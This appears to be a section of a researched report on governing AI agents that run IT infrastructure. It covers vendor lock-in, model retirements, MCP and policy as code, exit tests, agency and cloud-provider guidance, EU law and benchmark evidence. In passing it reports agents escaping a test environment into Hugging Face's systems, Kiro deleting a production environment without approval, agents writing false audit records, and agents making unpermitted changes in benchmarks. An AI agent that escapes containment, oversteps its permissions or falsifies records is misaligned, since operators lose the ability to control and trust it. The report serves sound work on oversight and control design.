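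Auditors do not seem to have settled whether an agent can act as the second person who approves a change. In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, a user of the compliance software Vanta asks whether anyone has passed an audit with no human approvers for some types of change. *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026) reports that the AICPA is revising the criteria and will take comments on the draft until 15 January 2027. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the AICPA is also backing a separate certification for AI systems and agents. For now, a company that wants to use an agent as the second person should get its auditor's agreement before the audit period begins. If the auditor rejects the control afterwards, months of changes may have no valid approval.

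## How can an organisation avoid dependence on one vendor?

An auditor who accepts an agent as a reviewer is judging how it behaves with a particular model. The supplier can withdraw that model, change its behaviour, raise its price or restrict who may use it, and an operator who can't switch suppliers has to accept the change. Vendor lock-in weakens a buyer's position on price, and when the agent can change production systems, it also gives the supplier a say in how the agent behaves.

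### Models that disappeared or changed

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models it had released three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

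Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban. General access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. Few companies can have built much on a model in three days, so the episode is better evidence of how fast access can end than of how much harm losing it does. Buying Fable 5 through a second cloud provider would not have helped, because the suspension applied there too.

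Fable 5 also returned with a new safety filter, which flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). When this happens, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An operations team could therefore get some of its diagnoses from a model it did not choose.

Users of the coding tool Cursor had more time to prepare for losing OpenAI's models. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026, and two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying the tool on 12 November. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI attributed the decision to past breaches of contract by Elon Musk's companies. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended the deadline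 when it arrived and dropped the plan on 2 December.

Losing OpenAI's models would have affected many Cursor users very little. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) reports that these models handled only about 5% of Cursor's model traffic, and users could choose another supplier's model in the same editor. They could also have used their own OpenAI key, but only for chat and agent requests. Background agents, automations and the command-line version, which an operations team is more likely than most to depend on, would have lost OpenAI's models.

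A vendor can also cut off a single customer. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reports that 60 employees of a company called Belo lost access over an unspecified breach of the usage policy and could appeal only through a web form.

### Ordinary retirements

Vendors retire most models on a schedule. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised versions and sometimes only two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster retirement. It will retire both GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice in *Model deprecations*. At both companies, requests to a retired model fail.

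Google redirects requests for some retired models to newer ones. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and eight weeks later it began sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. This keeps software running, but it can change an operational agent's decisions without anyone in the organisation using it changing anything. For an agent that can change production systems, a failed request is safer because somebody will notice it.

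Companies that buy models through another product also depend on that product's schedule for retiring them. At the end of July, GitHub (2026) announced that its coding assistant, Copilot, would drop Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on 1 September. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists later dates for Anthropic's own earliest retirement of these models, between late November 2026 and February 2027.

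Prices can also rise when a vendor retires a model. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), switching from GPT-5 mini to the replacement OpenAI recommends raises the price per million tokens from $0.25 to $1 for input and from $2 to $5 for output. A smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, is cheaper than GPT-5 mini, but a company can only benefit from the lower price if it can test whether Luna is good enough.

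### Where dependence builds up

| Layer | What makes it portable | What is hard to move |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A second model that the team has already tested | The model's judgement |
| Agent framework | Prompts and workflow steps kept as files in the company's own repository | Workflows built in a supplier's visual editor |
| Tool connections | A common protocol between agents and tools | Tools built into one supplier's agent |
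| Policies and approval rules | Rules written as code and enforced outside the agent | Approval settings inside a product |
| Logs and operational memory | Open formats, with copies the company holds | Old records and notes in a private format |

An organisation can depend on a vendor for its agent framework, the software that runs the agent's steps and manages its prompts. OpenAI scheduled its Agent Builder, its store of reusable prompts and its Evals testing service to close on 30 November 2026, eleven days before the scheduled shutdown of GPT-5. A company that used all of these and GPT-5 had six months' notice, but had to replace the model and the tool for testing its replacement at almost the same time. A company can avoid this by keeping its tests in its own repository.

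Moving an agent to another framework involves retesting it as well as redirecting its prompts. When Microsoft retired the Assistants API on its Azure cloud in August 2026, Collab365's *Azure OpenAI retires Assistants API next week* (2026) advised owners to retest permissions, output checks and failure handling.

Operational memory is easy to overlook because it accumulates gradually. After a year, the online shop's agent may have notes that checkout slows down every Monday during the stock import, or that a certain alert is usually false. Some products store these notes as embeddings, which are lists of numbers usable only by the model that produced them, so the company should keep the original text. AAIF also recommends recording who wrote each note and when, since an old or malicious note can mislead a replacement agent as easily as the original.

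### What the Model Context Protocol separates

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises the interface between an agent and its tools. The agent's software, called the client, requests a list of tools from a server, which returns each tool's name, description and inputs. The model chooses a tool, the client sends the call, and the server runs the tool and returns the result. The server doesn't need information about which model chose the tool.

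Connecting five agents to 20 systems could take 100 separate connectors without a shared protocol, but only five clients and 20 servers with one. A company that replaces its agent can keep all 20 servers, along with any permission checks they enforce.

Anthropic created MCP and donated it in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic, Block and OpenAI set up together. The foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects. Model Context Protocol (2025), the project's own announcement, says the existing maintainers keep control of the technical direction. Anthropic therefore can't withdraw the protocol as it can withdraw a model. However, the foundation is more neutral between the large AI and cloud suppliers than independent of them, because several of the largest are among its founders and backers.

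Open standards also change. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol removed the sessions that some servers relied on and marked several other features for later removal. According to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), marked features will remain for at least twelve months. By contrast, Google gave 18 days' notice when it replaced a preview version of its Antigravity agent and renamed most of the agent's built-in tools.

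MCP leaves a lot to each company:

- **Meaning.** Two servers can both offer a tool called `restart_service`, where one restarts a single machine and the other restarts all 12.
- **Policy.** AAIF notes that each deployment remains responsible for its own policies and their enforcement.
- **Administration.** mcp.directory's *MCP Foundation 2026* lists audit, single sign-on, gateway designs and the portability of configuration as work planned for 2026. The July version does include an extension for authorisation that a company manages centrally.
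- **Approval.** A server can now pause a call and ask for confirmation, for example before a query that would delete data. But the client returns the answer, so the exchange does not by itself prove that a person gave it. It can't replace a gate outside the agent.

### Portable records and rules

OpenTelemetry does a similar job for monitoring data. It is an open standard for describing and sending metrics, logs and traces. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation hosts it, along with Kubernetes. The shop's checkout service can send its data to a collector, a program that forwards it to one or more monitoring products. To change products, the team changes the collector's destination without changing the checkout code. The team can also send data to both the old and new products for a month to compare them.

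OpenTelemetry does not standardise how a product stores data, searches it, draws dashboards or triggers alerts. When a company changes products, old records stay in the old one unless somebody exports them. OpenTelemetry has conventions for describing calls to models and tools, but a company will probably have to define its own fields for approvals, gate decisions and what the approver saw.

Policy as code means writing the rules for allowing or blocking an agent's changes as text that a program evaluates. Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source engine, takes a description of a proposed change and returns a decision. The company can keep the rules in its own repository, review them like other code and use them with any agent. Some policy languages, such as HashiCorp's Sentinel, tie the rules to one supplier's products.

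Even rules written in an open language depend on the names of the tools they check. Google's agent used to create files with a tool called `write_file`, which is named `write_to_file` in the new version. A rule that denies `write_file` on protected files would not match the new name, so the gate would let the agent write to those files without raising an error. A rule that denies everything except a list of known tools would block the renamed tool, which is safer but causes more interruptions after a migration.

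### The example of Rancher Prime

SUSE sells Rancher Prime, a platform for managing Kubernetes clusters, with an AI assistant called Liz. Administrators can connect outside MCP servers to Liz. In SUSE's example, Liz investigates an application that isn't responding and finds a firewall rule blocking it. Liz can then open a ticket or change the firewall through another MCP server. For each connected agent, administrators can require human approval of actions and import guidelines from Markdown.

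The tools and guidelines in this design should be easy to move, because another MCP client can use the same firewall server and the guidelines are in Markdown, which any product can read. A customer who switched products would have to recreate the approval settings, which belong to Rancher, and the routing that sends each request to a specialist agent. A buyer should ask whether it can change the model behind Liz and export the record of approvals.

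Alongside this openness, SUSE (2026) also argues for running everything on one platform. The two positions are commercially compatible because MCP makes it easier to bring tools into Rancher. But a customer who follows the advice will have more to move if it leaves the platform.

### Why a new model needs new tests

A replacement model can behave differently even with the same tools and instructions. Some differences are easy to find. For example, GPT-5 accepted a reasoning setting called `minimal`, but TecAdmin notes that GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna do not. Differences in judgement are harder to detect and can be large. On the same replicated incidents, the worst model Wang and colleagues tested caused harm almost three times as often as the best.

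The team therefore has to decide which of the old model's permissions carry over to the new one. Sam's approval to replace version 42 with version 41 covers one exact change, so it doesn't matter which model proposed it. A standing rule that allows one rollback under conditions the gate checks also depends little on the model. But permission to fix minor incidents unsupervised was based on the old model's record, so the new model should start with read access and earn that permission again. The same applies to an auditor's agreement that an agent may act as a reviewer.

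OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on the current and new models and compare outputs, response time and cost before switching. For an agent that operates infrastructure, the comparison also needs cases where the right response is to refuse, ask for help or report missing evidence.

### An exit test

A team can test whether it could leave a supplier by rehearsing the loss of one. In a test copy of the shop's systems, someone revokes the main model's access key during a simulated checkout incident. The limits below are illustrative, and each team should set its own before the test.

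| Step | Pass if |
|---|---|
| Continue without any agent | An engineer diagnoses the fault and rolls back by hand within 20 minutes |
| Connect the second model | It can read evidence and make proposals within one working day, with no change to the tools or policies |
| Replay 60 past incidents, including ten where the agent should refuse | It diagnoses at least 90% as many as the old model and proposes no forbidden change |
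| Submit expired approvals, outdated versions and a database deletion | The gate denies every one |
| Rebuild one old change from exported records | An auditor can see who asked, who approved and what evidence they had, without the old supplier's software |
| Remove the old supplier | None of its credentials still works |

The first step matters most in a sudden cut-off, because the shop can survive a day without an agent if its engineers can still do the work.

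A clean result in the third step proves less than it seems to. If a model makes a forbidden proposal with probability $p$ in each independent run, the chance of seeing none in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 60 runs without a forbidden proposal, the true rate of such proposals could still plausibly be as high as 5%, and after 300 runs it could be as high as 1%. Repeating the same 60 incidents five times gives less assurance than running 300 different ones, because the repeated runs are not independent. At 60 proposals a shift, a 1% rate would mean a forbidden proposal roughly every other shift, so passing the test does not justify relaxing the gate.

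### Is one supplier safer?

An integrated product has advantages. Its supplier has tested the parts together, one support team handles faults, and the agents share information about the whole system. A company that assembles its own agent from several suppliers' parts has to work out for itself which part failed.

Connectors also give attackers more targets. Each MCP server is another program that may hold credentials, needs updates and returns text that the model will read. An open protocol makes servers easy to add, which is a good reason to keep a list of approved ones and remove those that nobody uses.

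A second supplier costs money and attention too. Suppose the shop has a 10% chance each year of losing its main model for 19 days, preparation would cut the disruption to one day, and each day without the agent costs £2,000 in extra staff time. Preparation then saves

$$0.1 \times 18 \times £2{,}000 = £3{,}600$$

a year on average. That might pay for a yearly exit test, but not for running two agents side by side. The calculation changes if the engineers can no longer manage without an agent, since a lost day could then mean a lost day of sales.

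*'This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be'* (Birchall, 2026) cites research by the cloud company CUDO Compute in which 43% of organisations put cost and performance ahead of keeping control within their own country. Marc Warner, chief executive of the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall that European companies have no ready alternative to American models, and recommended reducing the most critical dependencies first.

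A second supplier helps only if whatever stopped the first would not stop it too. Two American models, for example, could fall under the same government order. An open-weight model is a more independent fallback because a company can download it and run it on its own machines, where nobody can switch it off remotely. The company then has to provide the hardware and expertise, and the model may be less capable, so it might be sensible to use it only for reading evidence and drafting diagnoses.

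For most operators, the cheapest protection is probably to use one main product but keep the rules, tests, records and tool servers in forms they control.

### What European law requires

Since 12 September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given cloud customers the right to switch providers. A contract may require at most two months' notice, after which the provider normally has 30 days to complete the switch. If 30 days is not technically feasible, the provider can take up to seven months but must explain why. The customer then has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. Providers may charge for a switch only what it costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they may not charge for it at all. They can still pass on the cost of transferring data when a customer uses two services in parallel, so the rules slightly favour switching providers over using two.

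The Act covers software delivered as a cloud service, so it probably applies to many hosted agent products. It lets customers take their own data, including data generated by their use of the service, but not the provider's trade secrets. The shop could expect to take its logs but not the model. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed lighter rules for some custom-made services under older contracts. The switching rules protect customers who want to leave, but would not oblige a supplier to keep a retired model running.

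Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU have had stricter duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act since 17 January 2025. If a technology service supports a critical or important function, the firm must have a documented exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. The plan must identify alternatives and explain how the firm would move its services and data without disrupting its business. The contract must also require the supplier to keep the service running during a transition period.

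These duties may not cover a bank whose agent only summarises tickets, but they probably cover one whose agent restarts payment servers. For the second bank, something like the exit test above is close to a legal requirement. The hardest part may be the 19-day case, in which a government order stops the supplier from honouring the transition period it agreed to.

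## What do governments and cloud providers advise, and where do they disagree?

Most advice on AI agents that operate IT infrastructure is voluntary, although European banks are legally required to plan how they would leave a critical supplier. Cyber security agencies, cloud companies and Singapore's government have all published advice. They agree on much of it, but they would give different instructions to an engineer whose checkout service is failing.

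### The Five Eyes guidance

On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which it wrote with the US National Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, and the national cyber security agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance sorts the risks into five groups (CISA, 2026).

| Risk group | Example of what goes wrong | Part of the advice |
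|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs, and an attacker uses it | Issue credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them |
| Design and configuration | The system checks a permission once, at start-up, and keeps relying on the answer | Check identity and permission on every request |
| Behaviour | An agent reaches its goal in a way nobody wanted | State what the agent must not do, and test it with simulated attacks |
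| Structure | One agent's error spreads to the others | Isolate agents and restrict them to approved tools |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which agent caused an action | Keep a unified log of exchanges between agents |

The agencies illustrate the second group with a customer support agent that receives broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling component the agent uses. Because the agent still relies on its original permissions, the attacker can call account functions that should require a new check each time, and then reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The approved rollback that waited seven minutes in a queue had the same weakness, since the system could have checked once and acted later.

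A tool's description can create structural risk because agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. The agencies therefore recommend a standard format for descriptions, without persuasive language.

The agencies' general advice is to extend an organisation's existing security framework. An appendix lists ordinary precautions to take before introducing any agent, such as strong authentication and replacing long-lived secrets. The agencies also concede that governance designed for people does not always work for agents.

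They suggest separating duties among roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries and delegations that expire. They do not define the roles, but judging by their names, one agent plans, another reads and a third makes changes, much like the Observer, Probe and Executor in the AOI experiment. This design still needs a gate in front of the Actuator.

The agencies give their strictest advice in the introduction, where they say organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". That limit is hard to reconcile with their later rules for high-stakes actions, such as resetting systems and deleting critical records. Those rules may be an extra safeguard, because the agencies also want controls that stop agents approved for low-risk work from moving on to riskier work. Or the limit may apply only at first, since the agencies conclude by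 advising organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and deploy agents in stages.

Read strictly, the limit would rule out using agents for much of infrastructure operations. Even a read-only agent that diagnoses checkout errors may see customer data in the logs. The agencies also advise organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value, and that advice is easier to follow.

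### Australia's advice of July 2026

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published further advice on 24 July, after OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. It says agents could become a "powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders" and encourages organisations to keep adopting them. The directorate advises organisations to start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and expand an agent's autonomy and permissions as confidence in the safeguards grows. It also says people should approve high-impact or sensitive actions and be able to interrupt an agent, review its actions and reverse them where necessary.

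This supports reading the May limit as a starting point, but only one of the six agencies issued the July advice, which refers readers back to the joint guidance.

Human approval is difficult to require in cyber defence because an attack can progress while the agent waits. Suppose an agent finds signs of an intrusion on a checkout server and proposes to disconnect the server from the network. Waiting ten minutes might let the attacker reach the customer database, but acting on a false alarm could take the shop offline. Under the July advice, a person would have to approve the disconnection if the company rates it as high impact, however fast the attacker is moving.

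### What the cloud companies and Singapore add

AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* summarises the company's answer to a request for information that NIST's AI centre issued in January 2026. The first two principles are that secure development practices should cover models and prompts as well as ordinary code, and that traditional security controls still apply. The third, which AWS calls the most important for the design, is to put fixed controls outside the agent, because an attacker can override a model's instructions. The fourth is that an agent should earn greater autonomy through continuing evaluation.

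AWS also publishes an Agentic AI Lens for people who design such systems. Its *Design principles* page advises teams to treat prompts, tool lists and policies as code, so that each change is reviewed, tested and released in stages, and can be rolled back. The page also recommends a single trace covering an agent's reasoning steps, tool calls and handovers to other agents.

In its guide, Microsoft defines four autonomy levels: inform, suggest, execute on approval and execute autonomously. It expects most daily work to stay at "inform" and "suggest" for the first months. It lists operations that a person must always authorise, including production deployments, changes to deployment pipelines, access to secrets and exceptions to company policy. The guide is inconsistent about production deployments. In one passage, the agent may only suggest them and a person must carry them out, while in another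 the agent may make the change once it has passed an approval gate.

In a blog forecast for 2026, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation divides controls into four kinds (CNCF, 2026). Golden paths are approved templates for building infrastructure, guardrails block forbidden changes, safety nets detect failures and recover from them, and manual review covers high-risk, complex or financial decisions. The foundation predicts near-full autonomy for the first three.

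Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) publishes the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), now in version 1.5. The framework incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies and describes how some of them use agents.

Dayos, an automation company, replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. The company scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

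| Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms, with biweekly audits of a sample |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems, incorrect data mappings | Diagnose and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 10% | Production deployments, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

Dayos saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, but IMDA gives no error rate. The first row also looks too permissive. Dayos regards every action in it as reversible, but if the agent grants access to the wrong person, that person may read data before the access is withdrawn, and that can't be undone. IMDA doesn't explain how an access request in the first row differs from a permission change in the last.

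### The four principles compared

"Requires" in the table means the source calls something necessary or says that organisations must do it. None of the five sources is law. The AWS column covers AWS's security principles.

| Principle | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | AWS | Microsoft | CNCF | IMDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current evidence that people can inspect | Recommends grounding and a record of what the agent retrieved | Requires a record; omits current evidence | Recommends a record of changes; omits current evidence | Predicts constant checks for drift; omits a record of the agent's evidence | Recommends logs; current evidence appears only in a company example |
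| Suggestions separate from actions | Recommends separate roles, and approval for high-impact actions | Recommends approval for high-consequence actions | Requires approval for production changes | Recommends manual review for high-risk decisions only | Recommends approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions |
| Existing identity and audit controls | Recommends | Requires | Requires least privilege; recommends existing logs | Predicts automatic audit reports; omits agent identity | Recommends |
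| No dependence on one vendor | Omits | Omits | Omits | Omits | Partly: recommends alternatives if a supplier's controls are inadequate |

If a source leaves out a piece of advice, its publisher may still give that advice elsewhere. The Microsoft source, for example, is a single training unit, and both cloud companies publish much more.

Sources that agree in the table can also differ in practice. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want every agent to have its own identity. Microsoft explains that GitHub Copilot's agent mode uses the engineer's access when it runs in the engineer's session, and that only the cloud version has a separate identity. An organisation could follow Microsoft's advice on least privilege and still be unable to tell from its logs whether the engineer or the agent took an action.

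The first row is the weakest of the three that most sources address. Several call for a record of what an agent did, but none sets a maximum age for the evidence behind a change. The closest example is IMDA's account of Cyber Sierra, a company whose agent gave wrong answers because it relied on expired documents. The company fixed this by recording each document's version and expiry date and using these to select only current documents.

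### How much is the agreement worth?

An institution's recommendation is not evidence that a measure works, and none of these sources compares incidents at organisations that follow the advice with incidents at organisations that don't. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say existing tests can overlook critical security issues, which makes it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

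The similar recommendations from these five sources are also not independent. IMDA cites AWS and Microsoft, and AWS builds on NIST frameworks, which the Five Eyes agencies also recommend.

The cloud companies sell products for the problem they advise on. AWS presents its own Amazon Bedrock AgentCore as the way to put its principles into practice, and Microsoft directs readers to the logs of its own services. Their advice may still be good, since they run agents on a large scale and see many failures. But AWS published its principles after Kiro had deleted and recreated a production environment, reportedly without a second person's approval, and the post does not mention the incident. It would have been useful evidence for the fourth principle, since the company's own practice fell short.

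Security agencies have a bias too, since they deal with the consequences of breaches but not of outages prolonged by an agent waiting for approval.

### How much autonomy is acceptable?

Advice differs widely on the proposed rollback to version 41. Microsoft would have a person carry it out, or at least approve it. Dayos would not let its agent take any part in it. AWS would probably want a person to approve it at first, and might later let the agent act alone. In CNCF's forecast, the agent finds the cause and rolls back the service by itself. On a strict reading of the Five Eyes limit, the shop should not use an agent on its payment service at all.

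Microsoft and AWS disagree mainly about whether an agent's good record can justify giving it more autonomy. Microsoft says it can't for the riskiest operations, "regardless of how well-tested your agent instructions are". AWS thinks it often can. It advises teams to record what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened. If the results are consistently good, a team can review the agent's actions afterwards instead of approving them beforehand, and eventually let the agent perform that type of operation alone.

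This method is sensible, but AWS gives no number for "consistently good". By the same arithmetic as in the exit test, 300 rollbacks without a bad one would still be compatible with a true failure rate of 1%. A service that needs two rollbacks a week would take almost three years to reach 300, and its agent would probably have changed models several times by then. The method suits frequent, minor operations such as restarting a server, where a team can collect the evidence in weeks.

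The person's decisions are also a poor standard for judging the agent. Claude Code's users approve more than 90% of permission prompts, so an agent could match its reviewers' decisions almost every time even if they were hardly reading the prompts. A team should give more weight to what happened after each change.

AWS and Microsoft agree more closely on the most destructive actions. AWS expects some limits to remain for the foreseeable future, however well the agent performs, because certain actions have unacceptable consequences.

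### Does every consequential action need approval?

None of the governments or cloud providers reviewed here wants a person to approve every action. IMDA calls continuous oversight of all agent work impractical at scale. AWS warns that sending people too many requests makes them approve by reflex, and that it shifts liability to people who have been "placed in a position to fail".

They disagree about which consequential actions need human approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a person to approve every high-impact action in advance, even if the agent has a good record. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) would reserve human judgement for decisions such as architecture and large budgets, and let the agent handle restarts and rollbacks.

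CNCF's best argument is that harm continues while an agent waits for approval. In the checkout incident, 720 requests fail during every minute of the wait. IMDA's advice makes this worse at night, because it recommends refusing an action when no approver can be reached.

CNCF offers no data on how well autonomous repair works. It expects agents to reverse unauthorised changes to live systems instantly, but such an agent could undo an emergency fix that an engineer made by hand.

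A narrow standing rule could settle much of the dispute between the Five Eyes agencies and CNCF. The agencies ask for human approval before an agent acts, but they don't say whether people can give it through a rule, such as one that allows a single rollback within 15 minutes of a deployment. If they can, the agent could act at 3 a.m. on a decision a person had already made. The two positions still conflict if every rollback needs its own approval.

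They also differ on who should keep the records. CNCF predicts that the agent enforcing the guardrails will also write the audit reports. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would deny agents write access to logs, and AWS compares allowing such access to letting employees edit their own audit logs. The agencies and AWS have the stronger case, since Dai and colleagues showed that an agent's own software can write false records that pass verification.

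### Is dependence on a vendor a safety matter?

The Five Eyes agencies treat suppliers mainly as a way in for attackers. They recommend a register of trusted components and warn about malicious tools published under names that resemble legitimate ones. They do not discuss what happens when a trustworthy supplier withdraws its model.

IMDA comes closest to advising companies to plan for leaving a supplier, which AWS and Microsoft have a commercial reason not to encourage. It warns that outside suppliers' agents can be hard to observe and control, and advises companies to consider another supplier, an in-house system or a narrower use if the controls are inadequate. It also warns that staff may forget how to do critical work by hand, which becomes a problem when an agent is unavailable.

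Security guidance should cover lock-in because a supplier can change the model while the agent keeps working with the same permissions. The guidance could reasonably leave out other effects of lock-in. A price rise harms the budget, and if the supplier switches off the model, the infrastructure stays as it was, provided the engineers can still run it.

Some of the guidance addresses that danger in its advice on model updates. AWS recommends automated tests after every model update, and IMDA lists model updates among the changes that should trigger a review. Both measures depend on the customer knowing about the update, so requiring notice of model changes in the contract serves a safety purpose as well as a commercial one.

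### Which duties are law?

The EU's AI Act contains binding rules on logging and human oversight, but only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Critical digital infrastructure is one of the high-risk areas. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this area. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new date does not depend on technical standards being ready, so companies should not count on another delay.

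The rules do not apply to a high-risk system already in use on that date unless its design later changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that gives its agent a new model or new permissions in 2028 will have to consider whether that counts as a significant change.

Most operational agents will probably never be high-risk. The law firm McCann FitzGerald summarises the European Commission's draft guidelines in McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. An AI system in this area is high-risk only if it meets three conditions:

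- Its intended use is as a safety component, which means that it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm.
- That use concerns the management and operation of critical infrastructure.
- A government has designated the organisation using it as a critical entity under a separate EU directive.

The draft's example of a high-risk system is an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud data centre. Under the draft, systems that manage trouble tickets, optimise a network or predict its load are not high-risk, and neither are systems used only for cyber security. The Commission consulted on the draft until 23 June 2026, before the new regulation became law, but the regulation similarly excludes systems used solely for non-safety purposes, such as automation or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

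The AI Act therefore does not require logging or human oversight for the online shop's agent, even though the agent could stop every sale. This part of the Act addresses physical harm, but most damage by infrastructure agents so far has been to data and services.

Under the amended AI Act, any company that uses AI systems at work must take measures to help its staff understand AI. The Data Act and the Digital Operational Resilience Act cover switching suppliers and exit plans. National laws based on the EU's NIS2 Directive impose cyber security duties on many cloud and data-centre operators, whether or not they use agents.

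### When an agent can affect physical plant

Operational technology is the hardware and software that run physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines or a data centre's cooling. For guidance on governing AI in these settings, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners refer readers to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA and partner agencies published in December 2025.

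Rolling back an agent's changes does not undo physical damage. Restoring a cooling system's old settings does not repair servers that have already overheated. An IT agent can affect such equipment indirectly, for example by restarting the server that runs the cooling controls, so an operator needs to know which machines control physical equipment before setting the agent's permissions.

The European Commission's draft examples also classify systems partly by whether they act or only advise. A system that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, while one that analyses traffic without changing anything is not. The distinction is less clear for electricity. A system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions is high-risk, but one that detects anomalies for a human operator to check is not, and the same agent could fit both descriptions.

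## How strong is the evidence that these principles work?

Older systems engineering provides strong evidence that most of the four principles work in ordinary computer systems, and tests provide some evidence that they work with language-model agents. There is almost no evidence on whether they prevent harm in production. Governments and cloud companies agree on much of their advice, but their agreement does not show that the advice works.

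### The survey by Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues

Bilal and colleagues asked whether the safeguards around operational agents become stronger as the agents get more authority. They searched 16 groups of sources for work published between January 2020 and 28 August 2026, kept some older foundational work, and narrowed 2,914 unique records to 185.

| Type of record | Number | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
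| Direct evaluation of a language-model system or component in operations | 28 | How well it did on that task |
| Operations technology, often without a language model | 95 | That a mechanism works in its own setting |
| Research from other fields | 53 | An idea worth testing in operations |
| Standards and official guidance | 9 | What somebody requires or recommends |

These types of evidence are easy to confuse. For example, a program that checks network changes before they take effect is good evidence for having a gate, but it does not show that a language-model agent works well behind one.

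The 28 direct evaluations include eight benchmark studies, four frameworks or models, three safety evaluations and 13 operational systems. Of the 13 systems, one is a read-only assistant, seven are analysts with tools, and five are planners with limited write access. None is a broad closed-loop controller with independent checks.

The tests also become less realistic as the agents' authority grows. Six of the eight read-only systems had some connection to production, such as real incidents or a deployment report. Four of the five planners ran only in controlled settings. Nobody tested any of the 13 systems through the whole sequence of proposal, independent verification, execution and complete rollback.

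The evidence is fairly strong for fetching data and diagnosing faults, but much less complete for changing systems and recovering from a bad change. Bilal and colleagues call this pattern the capability–assurance gap. Published research has not shown that agents with write access are safe, but this gap in testing doesn't prove that they are unsafe.

The survey has weaknesses of its own. It did not have two people independently screen and classify each record, so nobody knows how often they would have agreed, and it did not register its method in advance. Companies describe some agents only in engineering reports or not at all, so the survey may miss privately tested controls. It also contains little recent work. Only five of the 185 records date from 2026, and only ten are preprints, where many new results on agents first appear.

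### What benchmarks show now

An agent can easily pass older benchmarks with a bad repair. AIOpsLab counts a repair as successful if every service is running afterwards, and IBM's ITBench counts it as successful if the alert clears. An agent could meet either test by deleting a queue of unprocessed orders. OpenRCA tests only whether an agent can identify the cause of a failure from recorded data, so the agent cannot do damage. AOI's scores on AIOpsLab came from models that are now old, so they are mainly of historical interest.

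*Incident-Arena*, published in October 2026, is much stricter. Its 20 tasks involve faults in realistic business applications, and the agent has an hour to fix each one. Software checks that the service has recovered while traffic continues. It also checks that the repair survives a restart or a repeat of whatever triggered the fault, that the data is intact, and that the agent changed only what the task allowed. Across ten models and 3,000 runs, the best configuration, which used GPT-6 Astra, passed 64.3% of the time.

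Of the 1,948 failures, 448 involved a change that the task did not permit, and in 782 the repair did not last. In 1,638 runs, the agents made every change in the reference solution, but 41% of those runs still failed. About half of these failures happened because the agent stopped before the service had recovered, and most of the others happened because it broke a safety rule, for example by moving a maintenance window to another unsafe time. These results support letting software outside the agent decide when a repair is finished.

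Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, found a similar gap between diagnosis and repair in 302 incidents on a test online shop. The strongest language-model methods named the right service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents but chose a valid repair in only 36.8% to 60.3%. An agent might restart a service when the failure required reversing a traffic rule. A correct diagnosis is therefore not enough reason to let the proposed repair through a gate.

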